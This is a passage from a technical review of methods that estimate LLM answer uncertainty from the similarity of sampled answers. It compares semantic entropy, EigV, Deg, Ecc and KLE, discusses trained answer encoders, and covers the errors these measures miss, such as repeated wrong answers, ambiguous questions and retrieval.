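$$T_q = \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^q}{q - 1}$$

At $q = 0$, every share raised to the power $q$ is 1, so $T_0$ is $k - 1$, which ranks questions exactly as EigV and Ecc do. $T_2$ is Deg. At $q = 1$ the fraction is 0/0, but its limit as $q$ approaches 1 is DSE. Raising $q$ reduces the influence of rare meanings, because a higher power shrinks a small share proportionally more than a large one.

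### Where the formulas disagree

A split of ten answers into 5 and 5 has fewer meanings than a split into 8, 1 and 1, but the probability is more evenly divided. The formulas differ on which is more uncertain:

| Score | 5, 5 | 8, 1, 1 | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigV | 2 | 3 | 8, 1, 1 |
| Ecc | 1.00 | 1.41 | 8, 1, 1 |
| DSE, or KLE with long diffusion | 0.69 | 0.64 | 5, 5 |
| Deg | 0.50 | 0.34 | 5, 5 |
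| KLE with default diffusion | 1.37 | 0.89 | 5, 5 |

The order changes at a $q$ of about 0.85, so DSE scores the even split only slightly higher, while Deg scores it clearly higher. At its default diffusion time, KLE is further from DSE than in the limit, because heat hasn't finished spreading within the groups, so a group of five still counts as slightly divided.

Disagreements like this are uncommon. Of the 861 pairs that can be made from the 42 possible patterns of group sizes for ten answers, DSE and Deg put only 28 in opposite orders. For example, DSE is higher for 7, 1, 1, 1 than for 5, 5 (0.94 against 0.69), while Deg is higher for 5, 5 (0.50 against 0.48). The cluster count matches the other two measures less closely. It gives the same score to both patterns in the 109 pairs with equal numbers of groups, and it reverses DSE's order on 15 pairs and Deg's on 45.

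Real questions produce some of the 42 patterns more often than others. When a model knows the answer, its samples often form a single group, so every formula gives its minimum value. With two groups, DSE and Deg both depend only on the size of the smaller group, so they rank such questions in the same order. They can rank two questions in opposite orders only if at least one of the questions has three or more groups.

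### When there are no groups at all

Graded similarities rarely form clean blocks, so it helps to look at the opposite extreme. Suppose every pair of different answers has the same similarity $w$. Each answer then has degree $1 + (m-1)w$, and

$$\mathrm{EigV} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)w}, \qquad \mathrm{Deg} = \frac{m-1}{m}\,(1 - w)$$

Both fall steadily as $w$ rises. KLE also falls, because heat spreads faster when the links are stronger. The three scores differ, but they would rank any set of such questions in the same order.

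Ecc never contradicts that ranking, but it gives many different values of $w$ the same score. With ten answers and an eigenvalue cutoff of 0.6, Ecc is 3 for every $w$ below 0.13 and 0 for every $w$ above it.

Most real matrices lie between these extremes, with loose groups and some similarity across them. The derivations don't cover those cases, and the formulas may handle partial similarities differently. But the derivations do show that a change in any of a matrix's main properties (the number of groups, how evenly the answers divide among them and how similar the answers are overall) tends to move all the scores in the same direction.

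### From similar rankings to similar AUROCs

AUROC depends only on how a score orders the wrong–right pairs, so two scores can differ only through the pairs that they order differently. Let $a$ be the share of pairs that only score A orders correctly, and $b$ the share that only score B does. If there are no ties,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_A - \mathrm{AUROC}_B = a - b$$

The scores disagree on a share $a + b$ of the pairs, so the difference can't be larger than $a + b$. This bound still holds when there are ties. A tie earns half credit, so a pair that one score ties and the other orders can add at most half as much to the difference as a pair they order in opposite ways.

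The actual difference is usually well below the bound, because each score ranks some of the disputed pairs correctly. If two scores disagree on 10% of pairs, and one ranks 60% of those correctly and the other 40%, the first leads by 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. That is roughly Deg's average lead over DSE in Wang and Zhang's comparison.

A near tie in AUROC is weak evidence that two formulas extract the same information. Two scores can disagree on many pairs and still have the same AUROC if they rank the same number of pairs correctly. Semantic entropy and EigV may be an example, since Chen and colleagues found that the two scores' lists of the most uncertain questions had less than a quarter of their questions in common. Such scores would make different mistakes, and a combination might beat both. Testing whether formulas extract the same information requires either searching for a better one or trying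 to combine the existing ones.

### Searching for the best possible formula

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict from the similarity matrix whether an answer was wrong, instead of designing another formula. The network's AUROC estimates the highest AUROC that any method using only that matrix can reach, provided no formula does much better than the network.

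Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B answered questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA. Each language model gave ten answers to each question at temperature 1, and an entailment model filled a ten-by-ten matrix with the probability that each answer entails each of the others. Each language model also gave one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong.

The network was a two-layer graph convolutional network. Each layer updates the numbers attached to an answer by mixing in those of similar answers, using the matrix as weights. Training adjusts how the layers transform these numbers until the output predicts the labels. Xue and colleagues drew the training and test samples independently, so the network couldn't score well just by memorising the training examples.

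Xue and colleagues then compared the network with semantic entropy, EigV, Ecc, KLE and the mean pairwise distance, which is the same as Deg. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the best formula came very close to the network. The result was similar when they measured accuracy on the answers kept after rejecting the most uncertain ones. They plot the gap but don't report its size as a number. Deg, KLE and EigV were consistently among the stronger formulas, although the best one varied between settings.

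This is the most direct evidence that formulas perform alike because the matrix contains little useful information beyond what they already capture. If they had missed a useful pattern, a network given the whole matrix and the right answers would have had a good chance of finding it.

### How firm is the ceiling?

A trained network's performance is only a lower bound on what is possible. A formula could do better if the network was too small or was trained on too few examples. We would expect the network and the best formula tested to perform similarly if both were near a true limit, but two imperfect methods could also perform similarly while falling short of it.

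The network's design also affects what it can detect. In a standard graph convolution, the weights on an answer and its neighbours add up to 1 if the groups are clean. If every answer also started with the same numbers, each layer would produce the same values for every answer whatever the group sizes, and the network couldn't distinguish a 5–5 split from ten identical answers. Xue and colleagues' network matched the best formulas, so it can't have been this limited, but another design might still find information that theirs missed.

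The comparison also makes the formulas look somewhat better than they might in practice. Xue and colleagues tried several settings for some of them, and the formula that came close to the ceiling was the best one for that model and dataset. Someone who must choose a formula in advance may get a result further below the ceiling. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that existing methods make near-maximal use of the matrix particularly when there is enough validation data to choose among them.

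Label errors also make every gap look smaller. Farquhar and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about 93% of the time, roughly as often as the raters agreed with each other. If 7% of the labels were wrong at random, and right and wrong answers were equally common, the gap between the best formula and the network would appear 14% smaller than it is, which is not enough to hide a large difference.

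A more important restriction is that the matrix leaves out the graded answer. It compares the ten sampled answers with one another, but GPT-4 graded an eleventh. If nine samples agree and one differs, the matrix doesn't show whether the graded answer agrees with the nine or the one. Scores for individual answers, such as semantic density, use that information, so this ceiling doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply to a matrix from a different comparison model, and Xue and colleagues raised it by adding answers from a second language model.

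### Combining the scores

If the formulas made different mistakes, a classifier that used several of them should beat the best single formula. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, trained such classifiers to improve confidence estimates, not to test whether the formulas were redundant.

They used the three sizes of GPT-4.1 and the open model Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from Natural Questions, from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from two multiple-choice sets, SciQ and CommonsenseQA. Each model gave 20 answers at temperature 1 and one answer with its most probable tokens, whose correctness the classifier had to predict. The inputs were of three kinds:

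- four scores from the similarity matrix, namely DSE (under the name "semantic entropy"), Deg, EigV and KLE
- the model's stated confidence in its own answer
- the model's record on the 20 most similar questions in a labelled reference set, including how similar each one was

They trained a logistic regression, which weights and adds the inputs, and a random forest, which can also use interactions between inputs. They reported the better of the two.

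The individual scores give some evidence of redundancy. Deg and KLE differed by at most 0.002 in AUROC across all 15 combinations of model and dataset, so including both probably adds almost nothing. EigV stayed within about 0.015 of them on three of the four datasets, but on SciQ it was ahead by 0.05 to 0.09 with every model.

That exception shows that the formulas aren't always interchangeable. It is hard to explain if the answers form clean groups, because a multiple-choice question has few possible answers, and with only one or two groups EigV would be the less informative score. The formulas probably give different results when the entailment model assigns partial similarity to answers it should have classified as the same or as contradictory. The SciQ results are also noisy, with standard deviations of up to 0.08 over five runs, and Deg and KLE did slightly worse than guessing with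 Llama 4 Maverick.

(The formula that Mbacke and colleagues print for Deg has the Laplacian where Lin and colleagues have the degree matrix. As printed, it would usually rank questions much as EigV does, which doesn't fit the results, so it is probably a misprint.)

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three GPT-4.1 models. The second column has the best of the four similarity scores for each model and dataset.

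| Dataset | Best similarity score | Stated confidence | Stated confidence and similar questions | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.662 | 0.689 | 0.699 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions | 0.728 | 0.717 | 0.736 | 0.775 |
| SciQ | 0.691 | 0.834 | 0.843 | 0.876 |
| SimpleQA | 0.761 | 0.639 | 0.659 | 0.774 |

The full combination beats the best similarity score on every dataset, by 0.185 on SciQ and 0.078 on CommonsenseQA. But stated confidence already beats the similarity scores on both, so much of the gain must come from it. On Natural Questions, stated confidence and the similarity scores are about equally good, and the combination beats the better one by 0.047, as expected if stated confidence and disagreement between samples reveal partly different errors.

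SimpleQA comes closest to isolating the similarity scores, because the combination's other inputs are weak there. The combination leads the best single similarity score by only 0.013 on average. By model, the difference is +0.013 for the full-size GPT-4.1, −0.004 for the mini version, +0.030 for the nano version and +0.009 for Llama 4 Maverick. None of these differences is larger than the combination's variation between runs (standard deviations of about 0.01 to 0.04). If the errors of DSE, Deg, EigV and KLE were usefully different, combining the scores should have produced a clearer gain here.

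Adding the similar questions to stated confidence raises the AUROC only slightly, by about 0.01 on the multiple-choice sets and 0.02 on the other two. Adding the four similarity scores raises it by a further 0.03 to 0.04 on three datasets and by 0.115 on SimpleQA. Sampling several answers is therefore still worthwhile when a model can state its confidence.

These results don't show how much the four similarity scores add to one another. A direct test would compare a classifier trained on all four with one trained on only the best, but Mbacke and colleagues trained neither. They argue for combining the scores anyway, since the others take little computation once the matrix exists. But the classifier also needs labelled questions from the same task, and their datasets had between 4,326 and 10,000 questions each. When labels are available, the SimpleQA and Natural Questions results suggest that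 adding a second kind of evidence helps more than adding a second formula for the same matrix.

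## Does a better comparison of answers help more than a better formula?

A summary formula can only use what the similarity matrix contains. If the best formulas already use most of it, a larger improvement may have to come from the comparison model that fills the matrix. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023, when they ran EigV, Deg and Ecc with three comparisons: the probability of entailment, the probability that there is no contradiction, and Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together.

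The table gives AUARC in percent, first averaged over their 12 combinations of model and dataset, then for LLaMA on Natural Questions (NQ).

| Comparison | EigV, average | Deg, average | Ecc, average | EigV, NQ | Deg, NQ | Ecc, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 40.4 |
| No contradiction | 70.5 | 70.5 | 69.7 | 37.0 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| Shared words | 70.3 | 70.6 | 70.3 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 39.8 |

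The choice of comparison mattered more than the choice of formula, but not by much. With entailment, the three formulas are 0.2 points apart on average, while switching Deg to either of the other comparisons lowers its score by 0.9 points. The differences are clearest on Natural Questions, where switching to non-contradiction lowers Deg's score with LLaMA by almost 4 points. Counting shared words works better there than non-contradiction, although it treats "walking" and "on foot" as having nothing in common.

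### What to do with neutral pairs

The entailment and non-contradiction comparisons differ only in how they treat neutral pairs.

The choice between entailment and non-contradiction can matter a lot, as with the question about the plague of Athens, where the model's ten explanations were mostly compatible but unrelated. If the entailment model were certain that every pair was neutral, EigV would be 10 with entailment and 1 with non-contradiction, as if all the answers agreed. For this question, Lin and colleagues found high uncertainty with entailment and low uncertainty with non-contradiction.

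Questions that ask for a name cause less trouble. When asked for the lead singer of the Stylistics, a model named ten different people. Those answers contradict one another, so all three comparisons indicated high uncertainty.

The methods in earlier sections differ in how they treat neutral pairs. The table shows the similarity each method assigns if the entailment model is certain of its labels, where 1 means the answers count as the same. The middle column covers the common case where one answer adds a detail to the other.

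| Rule | Entailment one way, neutral the other | Neutral both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bidirectional entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Looser rule for biographies | 1 | 0 |
| Average entailment probability | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kernel language entropy (KLE), semantic density | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| No contradiction | 1 | 1 |

No fixed value is right for every neutral pair, because the label covers both answers that differ only in detail and unrelated explanations.

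### Swapping one ready-made model for another

Farquhar and colleagues tried both DeBERTa and general-purpose language models for judging entailment. For sentence-length answers, they chose GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters. For the short answers in their biography experiment, DeBERTa detected errors better but missed slightly more entailments, so they paired it with the looser merging rule. Hoche and colleagues cite this work as evidence that swapping one ready-made comparison model for another brings only limited improvement.

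In *CSS*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2024) kept EigV, Deg and Ecc but replaced the entailment model with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP turns each answer into a vector. The method multiplies two answers' vectors entry by entry and computes the answers' similarity from the products. On the datasets that Lin and colleagues had used, AUARC rose by 1.5 to 2 points on average when answers were labelled by word overlap.

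With labels from GPT-3.5, Deg gained an average of 1.2 points across LLaMA and OPT. But Ao and colleagues report lower scores for the entailment-based version than Lin and colleagues published for the same models and datasets. Against Lin and colleagues' scores, Deg's gain is only 0.1 points. Lin and colleagues tuned the entailment model's temperature, which may explain the difference.

Other ready-made encoders did about as well as CLIP. On LLaMA's answers to TriviaQA questions, Ecc had an AUROC of 0.862 with BERT, 0.865 with DeBERTa's internal features, 0.870 with Sentence-BERT and 0.872 with CLIP.

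### Where ready-made models go wrong

Hoche and colleagues argue that these differences are small because none of the ready-made models makes the right comparison. An uncertainty measure depends on whether two texts give the same answer to a particular question, but entailment models test for logical implication, and general text encoders compare topics and wording.

They tested this on pairs of answers to questions from a version of Natural Questions, with 1,000 pairs of each kind except in the last row, which has 491. The right-hand column shows the results for an encoder they trained themselves.

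| Pair | Same answer? | Ready-made model | Its mean similarity | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Correct sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | General encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Correct sentence and a copy with the key fact changed | No | General encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
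| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | No | Language model's hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |

In their example of the first kind, one answer to who wrote *The Origin of Species* is just "Charles Darwin", and the other adds that he published it in 1859. The longer answer entails the shorter one but not vice versa, so even a perfect entailment model would average 0.5 over the two directions. The score is therefore low partly because entailment in both directions is the wrong test of whether two answers agree. But 0.29 is well below 0.5, which suggests that the model also missed many entailments that do hold.

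The general encoder has the opposite problem. If "Charles Darwin" becomes "Alfred Wallace" in an otherwise identical sentence, almost all the words still match.

These averages don't show how well each model separates equivalent pairs from contradictory ones. A similarity of 0.91 for contradictory answers wouldn't harm a ranking if equivalent answers reliably scored 0.97. Hoche and colleagues also tested each ready-made model mainly on pairs chosen to expose its weakness, and they give no figure for the entailment model on contradictory pairs. The trained encoder also had an advantage because its training questions came from a different part of the same dataset.

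### Training an encoder to compare answers

The trained encoder reads the question together with one answer and turns them into a vector $\phi$ of length 1. The similarity of two answers is the dot product of their vectors:

$$s(y_i, y_j \mid x) = \langle \phi_i, \phi_j \rangle$$

This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

To make the training data, Hoche and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 3,160 questions ten times each, and Qwen2.5 32B marked every answer right or wrong against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. From each of these they drew triplets consisting of a right answer $a$, another right answer $p$ and a wrong answer $n$. Training minimises

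$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(a, n) - s(a, p) + 0.2\bigr)$$

If the two right answers have a similarity of 0.9 and the wrong one has a similarity of 0.8 to $a$, the loss is 0.1. The loss is zero when the gap between the two similarities is at least 0.2. Two wrong answers are never used as a matching pair, because they may be wrong in different ways.

Training the encoder helped most when it included wrong answers to the same question. Before training, the encoder detected errors with a mean AUROC of 0.679. Training only on pairs of right answers lowered this to 0.650, probably because it didn't teach the encoder to keep different answers apart. Adding answers to other questions as negative examples raised it to 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. Answers to the same question share a topic and often most of their wording, so to tell them apart the encoder has to learn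 which part of the text answers the question.

The choice of starting model mattered much less. Six different encoders, all trained in this way, scored between 0.750 and 0.759.

The method also takes much less compute to compare answers. For 20 answers, the encoder runs 20 times, while an entailment model runs up to 380 times. Hoche and colleagues measured 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per question for the method and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the entailment model, excluding the time to generate the answers.

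### Old formulas with a new matrix

Hoche and colleagues then used the encoder's similarities in existing formulas. They tested three text models (Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral 7B) on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and WebQuestions, and three models that answer questions about images on ADVQA, OKVQA and VizWiz. None of the encoder's training data came from these models or datasets. Each model generated 20 answers per question at temperature 1, and Llama 3.1 70B graded a separate answer made up of the model's most probable tokens.

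The table gives mean AUROCs for all 18 combinations and then for the 12 that don't use TriviaQA or WebQuestions. The ready-made model is a large version of DeBERTa in the first four rows and a general encoder in the last row.

| Formula | Ready-made, all 18 | Trained, all 18 | Ready-made, 12 | Trained, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy (DSE) | 0.612 | 0.724 | 0.650 | 0.698 |
| Semantic entropy (SE) | 0.610 | 0.726 | 0.650 | 0.700 |
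| KLE, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| KLE, Matérn kernel | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.703 | 0.736 |
| Entropy of the similarities' eigenvalues | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.684 | 0.740 |

The last formula is KLE without the heat-diffusion step. A matrix of dot products is always positive semidefinite, so dividing it by the number of answers is enough to make it a valid kernel. With the trained encoder, this simpler formula does as well as KLE, so diffusion seems to add nothing once the comparison is good.

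Across all 18 combinations, replacing SE with KLE while keeping the entailment model raised the AUROC by 0.067. Replacing the entailment model while keeping SE raised it by 0.116, and changing both raised it by 0.146. A better comparison therefore helped more than a better formula, and most of its benefit remained when KLE was already in use.

The encoder improved 120 of 126 individual results. That count includes two kinds of measure missing from the table, one based on the language model's hidden states and one on token entropy. Three of the six losses were for KLE on ADVQA and three for token entropy on HotpotQA. The 126 results are far from independent, since they share the same 18 sets of answers and a single trained encoder. The results depend little on how Hoche and colleagues decided which questions a model got right. The gains were slightly larger when they used the majority verdict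 on the 20 samples instead of the verdict on one answer.

KLE's calibration hardly improved, though. Its expected calibration error, measured after fitting the scores to held-out questions, averaged 0.146 with the entailment model and 0.142 with the encoder. SE's error fell from 0.194 to 0.140.

Token entropy averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens of a single answer, so it doesn't compare answers. The encoder can still help by giving each token a weight equal to the length of the token's vector before averaging. In 232 correct answers from Mistral, the token with the highest weight was part of the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a random token. With these weights, token entropy's mean AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.678, despite the losses on HotpotQA.

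### Do graded formulas still have an advantage?

The gap between SE and KLE with the heat kernel shrinks from 0.067 to 0.030 with the trained encoder, but it doesn't disappear. Much of what remains may come from the clustering threshold. SE and DSE need a yes-or-no decision, so Hoche and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster if their similarity was above 0.5. They also tried other thresholds with DSE:

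| Threshold | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC of DSE | 0.656 | 0.693 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.751 |

At a threshold of 0.7, DSE is 0.005 behind KLE, and its score is still rising. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 for their main results because choosing a threshold from the test results would have made the encoder look better than it is. Someone applying the method to new questions wouldn't know the best threshold. A graded formula avoids that choice, which may be its main remaining advantage.

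### How weak were the baselines?

The large average gain from the encoder depends heavily on two datasets, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. On the other four, a better formula helped about as much as a better comparison. Replacing the entailment model with the encoder raised SE's AUROC by 0.050, while replacing SE with KLE raised AUROC by 0.041 with the heat kernel and 0.053 with the Matérn kernel.

With the entailment model, SE did unusually badly on the two datasets left out. Its AUROC was 0.46 on TriviaQA and 0.44 on WebQuestions with Phi-3.5-mini, and 0.47 on WebQuestions with Mistral, all worse than guessing. The prompts are a likely cause. Hoche and colleagues deliberately put no limit on the length or form of the answers, so the models could add different details each time. If a model adds more when it knows a subject well, strict entailment can split its correct answers into more clusters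 than its wrong ones.

Farquhar and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and semantic entropy averaged 0.790 in their tests, compared with 0.610 here. They also used different language models and a different entailment model, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Still, the encoder would probably help less with short answers, which contain less extra detail that could cause an entailment model to make errors.

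Hoche and colleagues used only DeBERTa as the entailment model, so their baseline also leaves open whether a large language model would be better at judging whether two answers to the question agree. Such a model would be slower than DeBERTa, but it might recognise that "Charles Darwin" and a longer sentence naming him give the same answer.

### Did the encoder learn to compare answers or to spot wrong ones?

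The encoder was trained on right-or-wrong labels for 31,600 answers, while the methods it improved need no labels, so the test is somewhat unequal. Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder never receives such a label as input and that they trained it to test how much the comparison of answers matters, not to propose a new supervised method.

A more serious concern is that the encoder could have learned from the labels to scatter answers that look wrong, even if they agree with each other. Training pulls right answers together but never wrong ones. Scattering wrong answers would raise the encoder's AUROC without making it better at comparing meanings.

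Hoche and colleagues check this with an example. Two sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.980, and two that both name Paris have 0.975. The scores are nearly equal, as they should be, but the example covers only one very easy question. A stronger test would compare many pairs of matching wrong answers with pairs of matching right ones.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence, although they ran it for a different purpose. They trained and tested a version of the encoder without giving it the question. This version had no way to determine whether "Paris" was correct, yet its mean AUROC was 0.742, compared with 0.759 for the full version and 0.679 for the untrained encoder. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on judging whether an answer fits the question. The encoder might still have learned to detect signs of error in the answer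 itself, such as hedging.

The labels also count some different answers as the same, because Hoche and colleagues assume that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. If the task is to name a piece by Beethoven, the training would pull "Für Elise" and "Moonlight Sonata" together. Treating them as similar could still improve error detection, since both are correct.

### Why a better comparison can exceed the earlier ceiling

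These results are consistent with those of Xue and colleagues, whose trained network did hardly better than the best existing formulas, because that limit on improvement applies only to the entailment model's matrix.

Suppose ten answers to one question all name Darwin, each with a different extra detail, while ten answers to another question give unrelated explanations. If the entailment model assigns an entailment probability of zero to every pair in both cases, the two matrices are identical, so any formula or network that uses only the matrix must give both questions the same score. The text of the answers still differs, and a comparison model that recognises Darwin's name as the common answer can record that difference in the matrix.

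SE can still score lower than KLE on the same entailment judgements, because only the best formula in each setting came close to the ceiling. With the trained encoder, the three graded formulas in the table are within 0.003 of one another on average. They may also be close to the new matrix's ceiling, but Hoche and colleagues did not train a network to check.

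## Which errors do all these measures miss, and what extra information finds them?

A better comparison model measures more accurately how far the sampled answers agree. But agreement doesn't establish whether the answers are correct, because the samples can all repeat the same wrong answer or give different correct ones.

Suppose ten samples all name Athens as the city whose patron god was Zeus. Every entry of the similarity matrix is 1, just as if all ten had named Olympia. In both cases, EigV is 1, Deg and discrete semantic entropy (DSE) are 0, and answer-level Deg gives every answer the highest confidence. Any formula or network that uses only the matrix will therefore give the same result for Athens as for Olympia.

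Suppose a model has to name an animal that lives in the desert, and its ten samples name ten different animals, all correct. If the comparison model treats them as unrelated, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ten different guesses at the lead singer of the Stylistics would produce the same matrix, although at most one guess can be right. For both questions, EigV is 10, Deg is 0.9 and DSE is 2.30.

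A better comparison model can't tell Athens from Olympia either, because ten identical wrong answers agree as fully as ten identical right ones. If it rated all the desert animals as similar, it would be judging correctness as well as comparing meanings. Hoche and colleagues cite their May 2026 position paper, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*, for the general point that disagreement and reliability should not be confused. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that most current methods are just unsupervised clustering, with no connection to the facts.

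### Wrong answers that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common repeated errors are. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as that answer. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Resampling can therefore reveal a smaller share of a larger model's errors. At the more usual temperature of 1, fewer errors would meet the definition.

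Tan and colleagues then tested error detection on each kind of error separately, with equal numbers of errors in the two test sets. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two datasets. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. Tan and colleagues trained it on labelled answers from one dataset and tested it on the other.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
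|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (SE) | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Answer probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

SE's score of 0.46 is almost automatic, because SE measures disagreement and Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of it. SE can hardly rate them as more uncertain than right answers. The selection didn't force the other methods' scores to drop, so those drops are more informative. In their token probabilities and hidden states, too, repeated errors look more like right answers than other errors do.

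A measure's overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors. With the table's values, SE would score about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were.

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it has learned a falsehood, or despite being able to give the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors of the second kind. They counted an answer as known if the model gave it in all six attempts with a plain prompt. They then asked those questions again with other harmless prompts, such as an instruction to be accurate, and the models got 3% to 14% of them wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

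Models were confident in between 9% and 43% of these errors, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. With SE as the measure, the range for instruction-tuned models was 15% to 31%. These figures depend on the cutoff for confidence, which Simhi and colleagues chose to best separate right answers from wrong ones. Any imperfect measure would leave some errors on the confident side of that cutoff.

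They therefore checked whether the same errors stayed confident when the prompt changed. On Natural Questions, with SE as the measure, the overlap between two prompts' sets of confident errors averaged 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors the same size. The overlap is larger than chance would produce, but most of the confident errors depend on the prompt. Asking the question in several ways should expose some errors that resampling a single prompt would miss.

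### Questions with several good answers

*Why Don't You Know?* tests what happens when a question has more than one right answer, using 539 sets of three related questions written for the purpose. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third lacks context the model would need, and the only right response is to ask for clarification.

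The table gives prediction–rejection ratios averaged over five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The ratio measures how much of the possible gain over random rejection a score achieves as a system rejects up to 75% of the answers. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. The last column combines single-answer and ambiguous questions.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions |
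|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| SE | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Ecc | 0.553 | 0.415 | 0.397 |
| Cluster count | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |

Every score does worse in the second column, and their ranking changes. Semantic density leads SE by 0.055 on questions with one right answer but trails it by 0.037 on questions with several. A test that uses only questions with one right answer can therefore favour a measure that does worse on more open questions.

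Token probabilities don't solve the problem, because spreading probability over many answers lowers them and also makes the samples disagree. If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ good answers, each has probability $1/N$ and a negative log-probability of $\ln N$. For ten desert animals that is 2.30, the same as for ten equally likely guesses at a singer's name.

Ambiguous questions usually caused the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification. They tended to choose one reading and answer consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong because they lacked knowledge.

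Ambiguity can also increase disagreement. Ilia and Aziz (2024) show this in *Variability Need Not Imply Error* with the question "What is a date?" One sample might describe a fruit, another a calendar day and another a romantic meeting. All three are good answers, but SE is as high as if they were three different wrong ones. An ambiguous question can therefore produce too much certainty or too little, depending on whether the model keeps to one reading.

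### Answers that use retrieved documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. The documents often make the samples agree more, whether or not the answer is right. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five conditions, called axioms, for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a document. The axioms assume that the document is accurate.

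In their example, the model must name Manchester United's stadium, which is Old Trafford. Uncertainty should fall if the model answers "Old Trafford" both with and without a document that confirms it, and rise if the model keeps answering "Wembley Stadium" despite a document that contradicts it.

The table gives the average EigV before and after retrieval for all five conditions, using Llama 2 7B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The first four rows use ordinary keyword search, and the last uses deliberately irrelevant documents.

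| Effect of the document | Uncertainty should | EigV before | EigV after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps its right answer | Fall | 1.95 | 1.17 |
| The model keeps its wrong answer | Rise | 2.45 | 1.34 |
| A wrong answer becomes right | Fall | 4.13 | 1.14 |
| A right answer becomes wrong | Rise | 2.59 | 1.45 |
| The document is irrelevant and the answer stays the same | Stay the same | 2.27 | 2.22 |

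EigV, Deg, Ecc and SE all fall in both cases where they should rise. None of the measures Soudani and colleagues tested met all five conditions.

Adding even irrelevant documents to the prompt made Mistral 7B's answers look certain. The average EigV on PopQA was 4.18 without documents and 1.08 with either irrelevant or relevant ones. A threshold chosen without retrieval would accept nearly every answer once the prompt contains a document.

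The measures still have some use after retrieval. The wrong answers in the table have a higher average EigV (1.34 and 1.45) than the right ones (1.17 and 1.14), as they should, but the gap is much smaller than before.

The document contains information that the similarity matrix lacks. To use it, Soudani and colleagues multiply the uncertainty score by a factor that depends mostly on whether the document supports the answer. In their best version, a fact-checking model called MiniCheck rates that support from 0 to 1. If the answer is the same with and without the document, the factor is 0.20 for full support and 1.15 for no support.

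With a different search method, the correction raised EigV's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.74 on Natural Questions, from 0.70 to 0.78 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.72 on PopQA. But a factor of 1.15 is too small to undo the effect of retrieval on answers that stay wrong, since it would raise the 1.34 in the table to only 1.54, far below the original 2.45. The method also depends on accurate documents, because if the model copies a mistake from one, the correction makes the wrong answer look even more certain.

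### Asking a second model

Without a trusted document, another source of information is a second language model. Xue and colleagues sample ten answers from each model and use an entailment model to fill a second matrix, whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ compares answer $j$ from the first model with answer $k$ from the second. They then combine the average distances in the two matrices:

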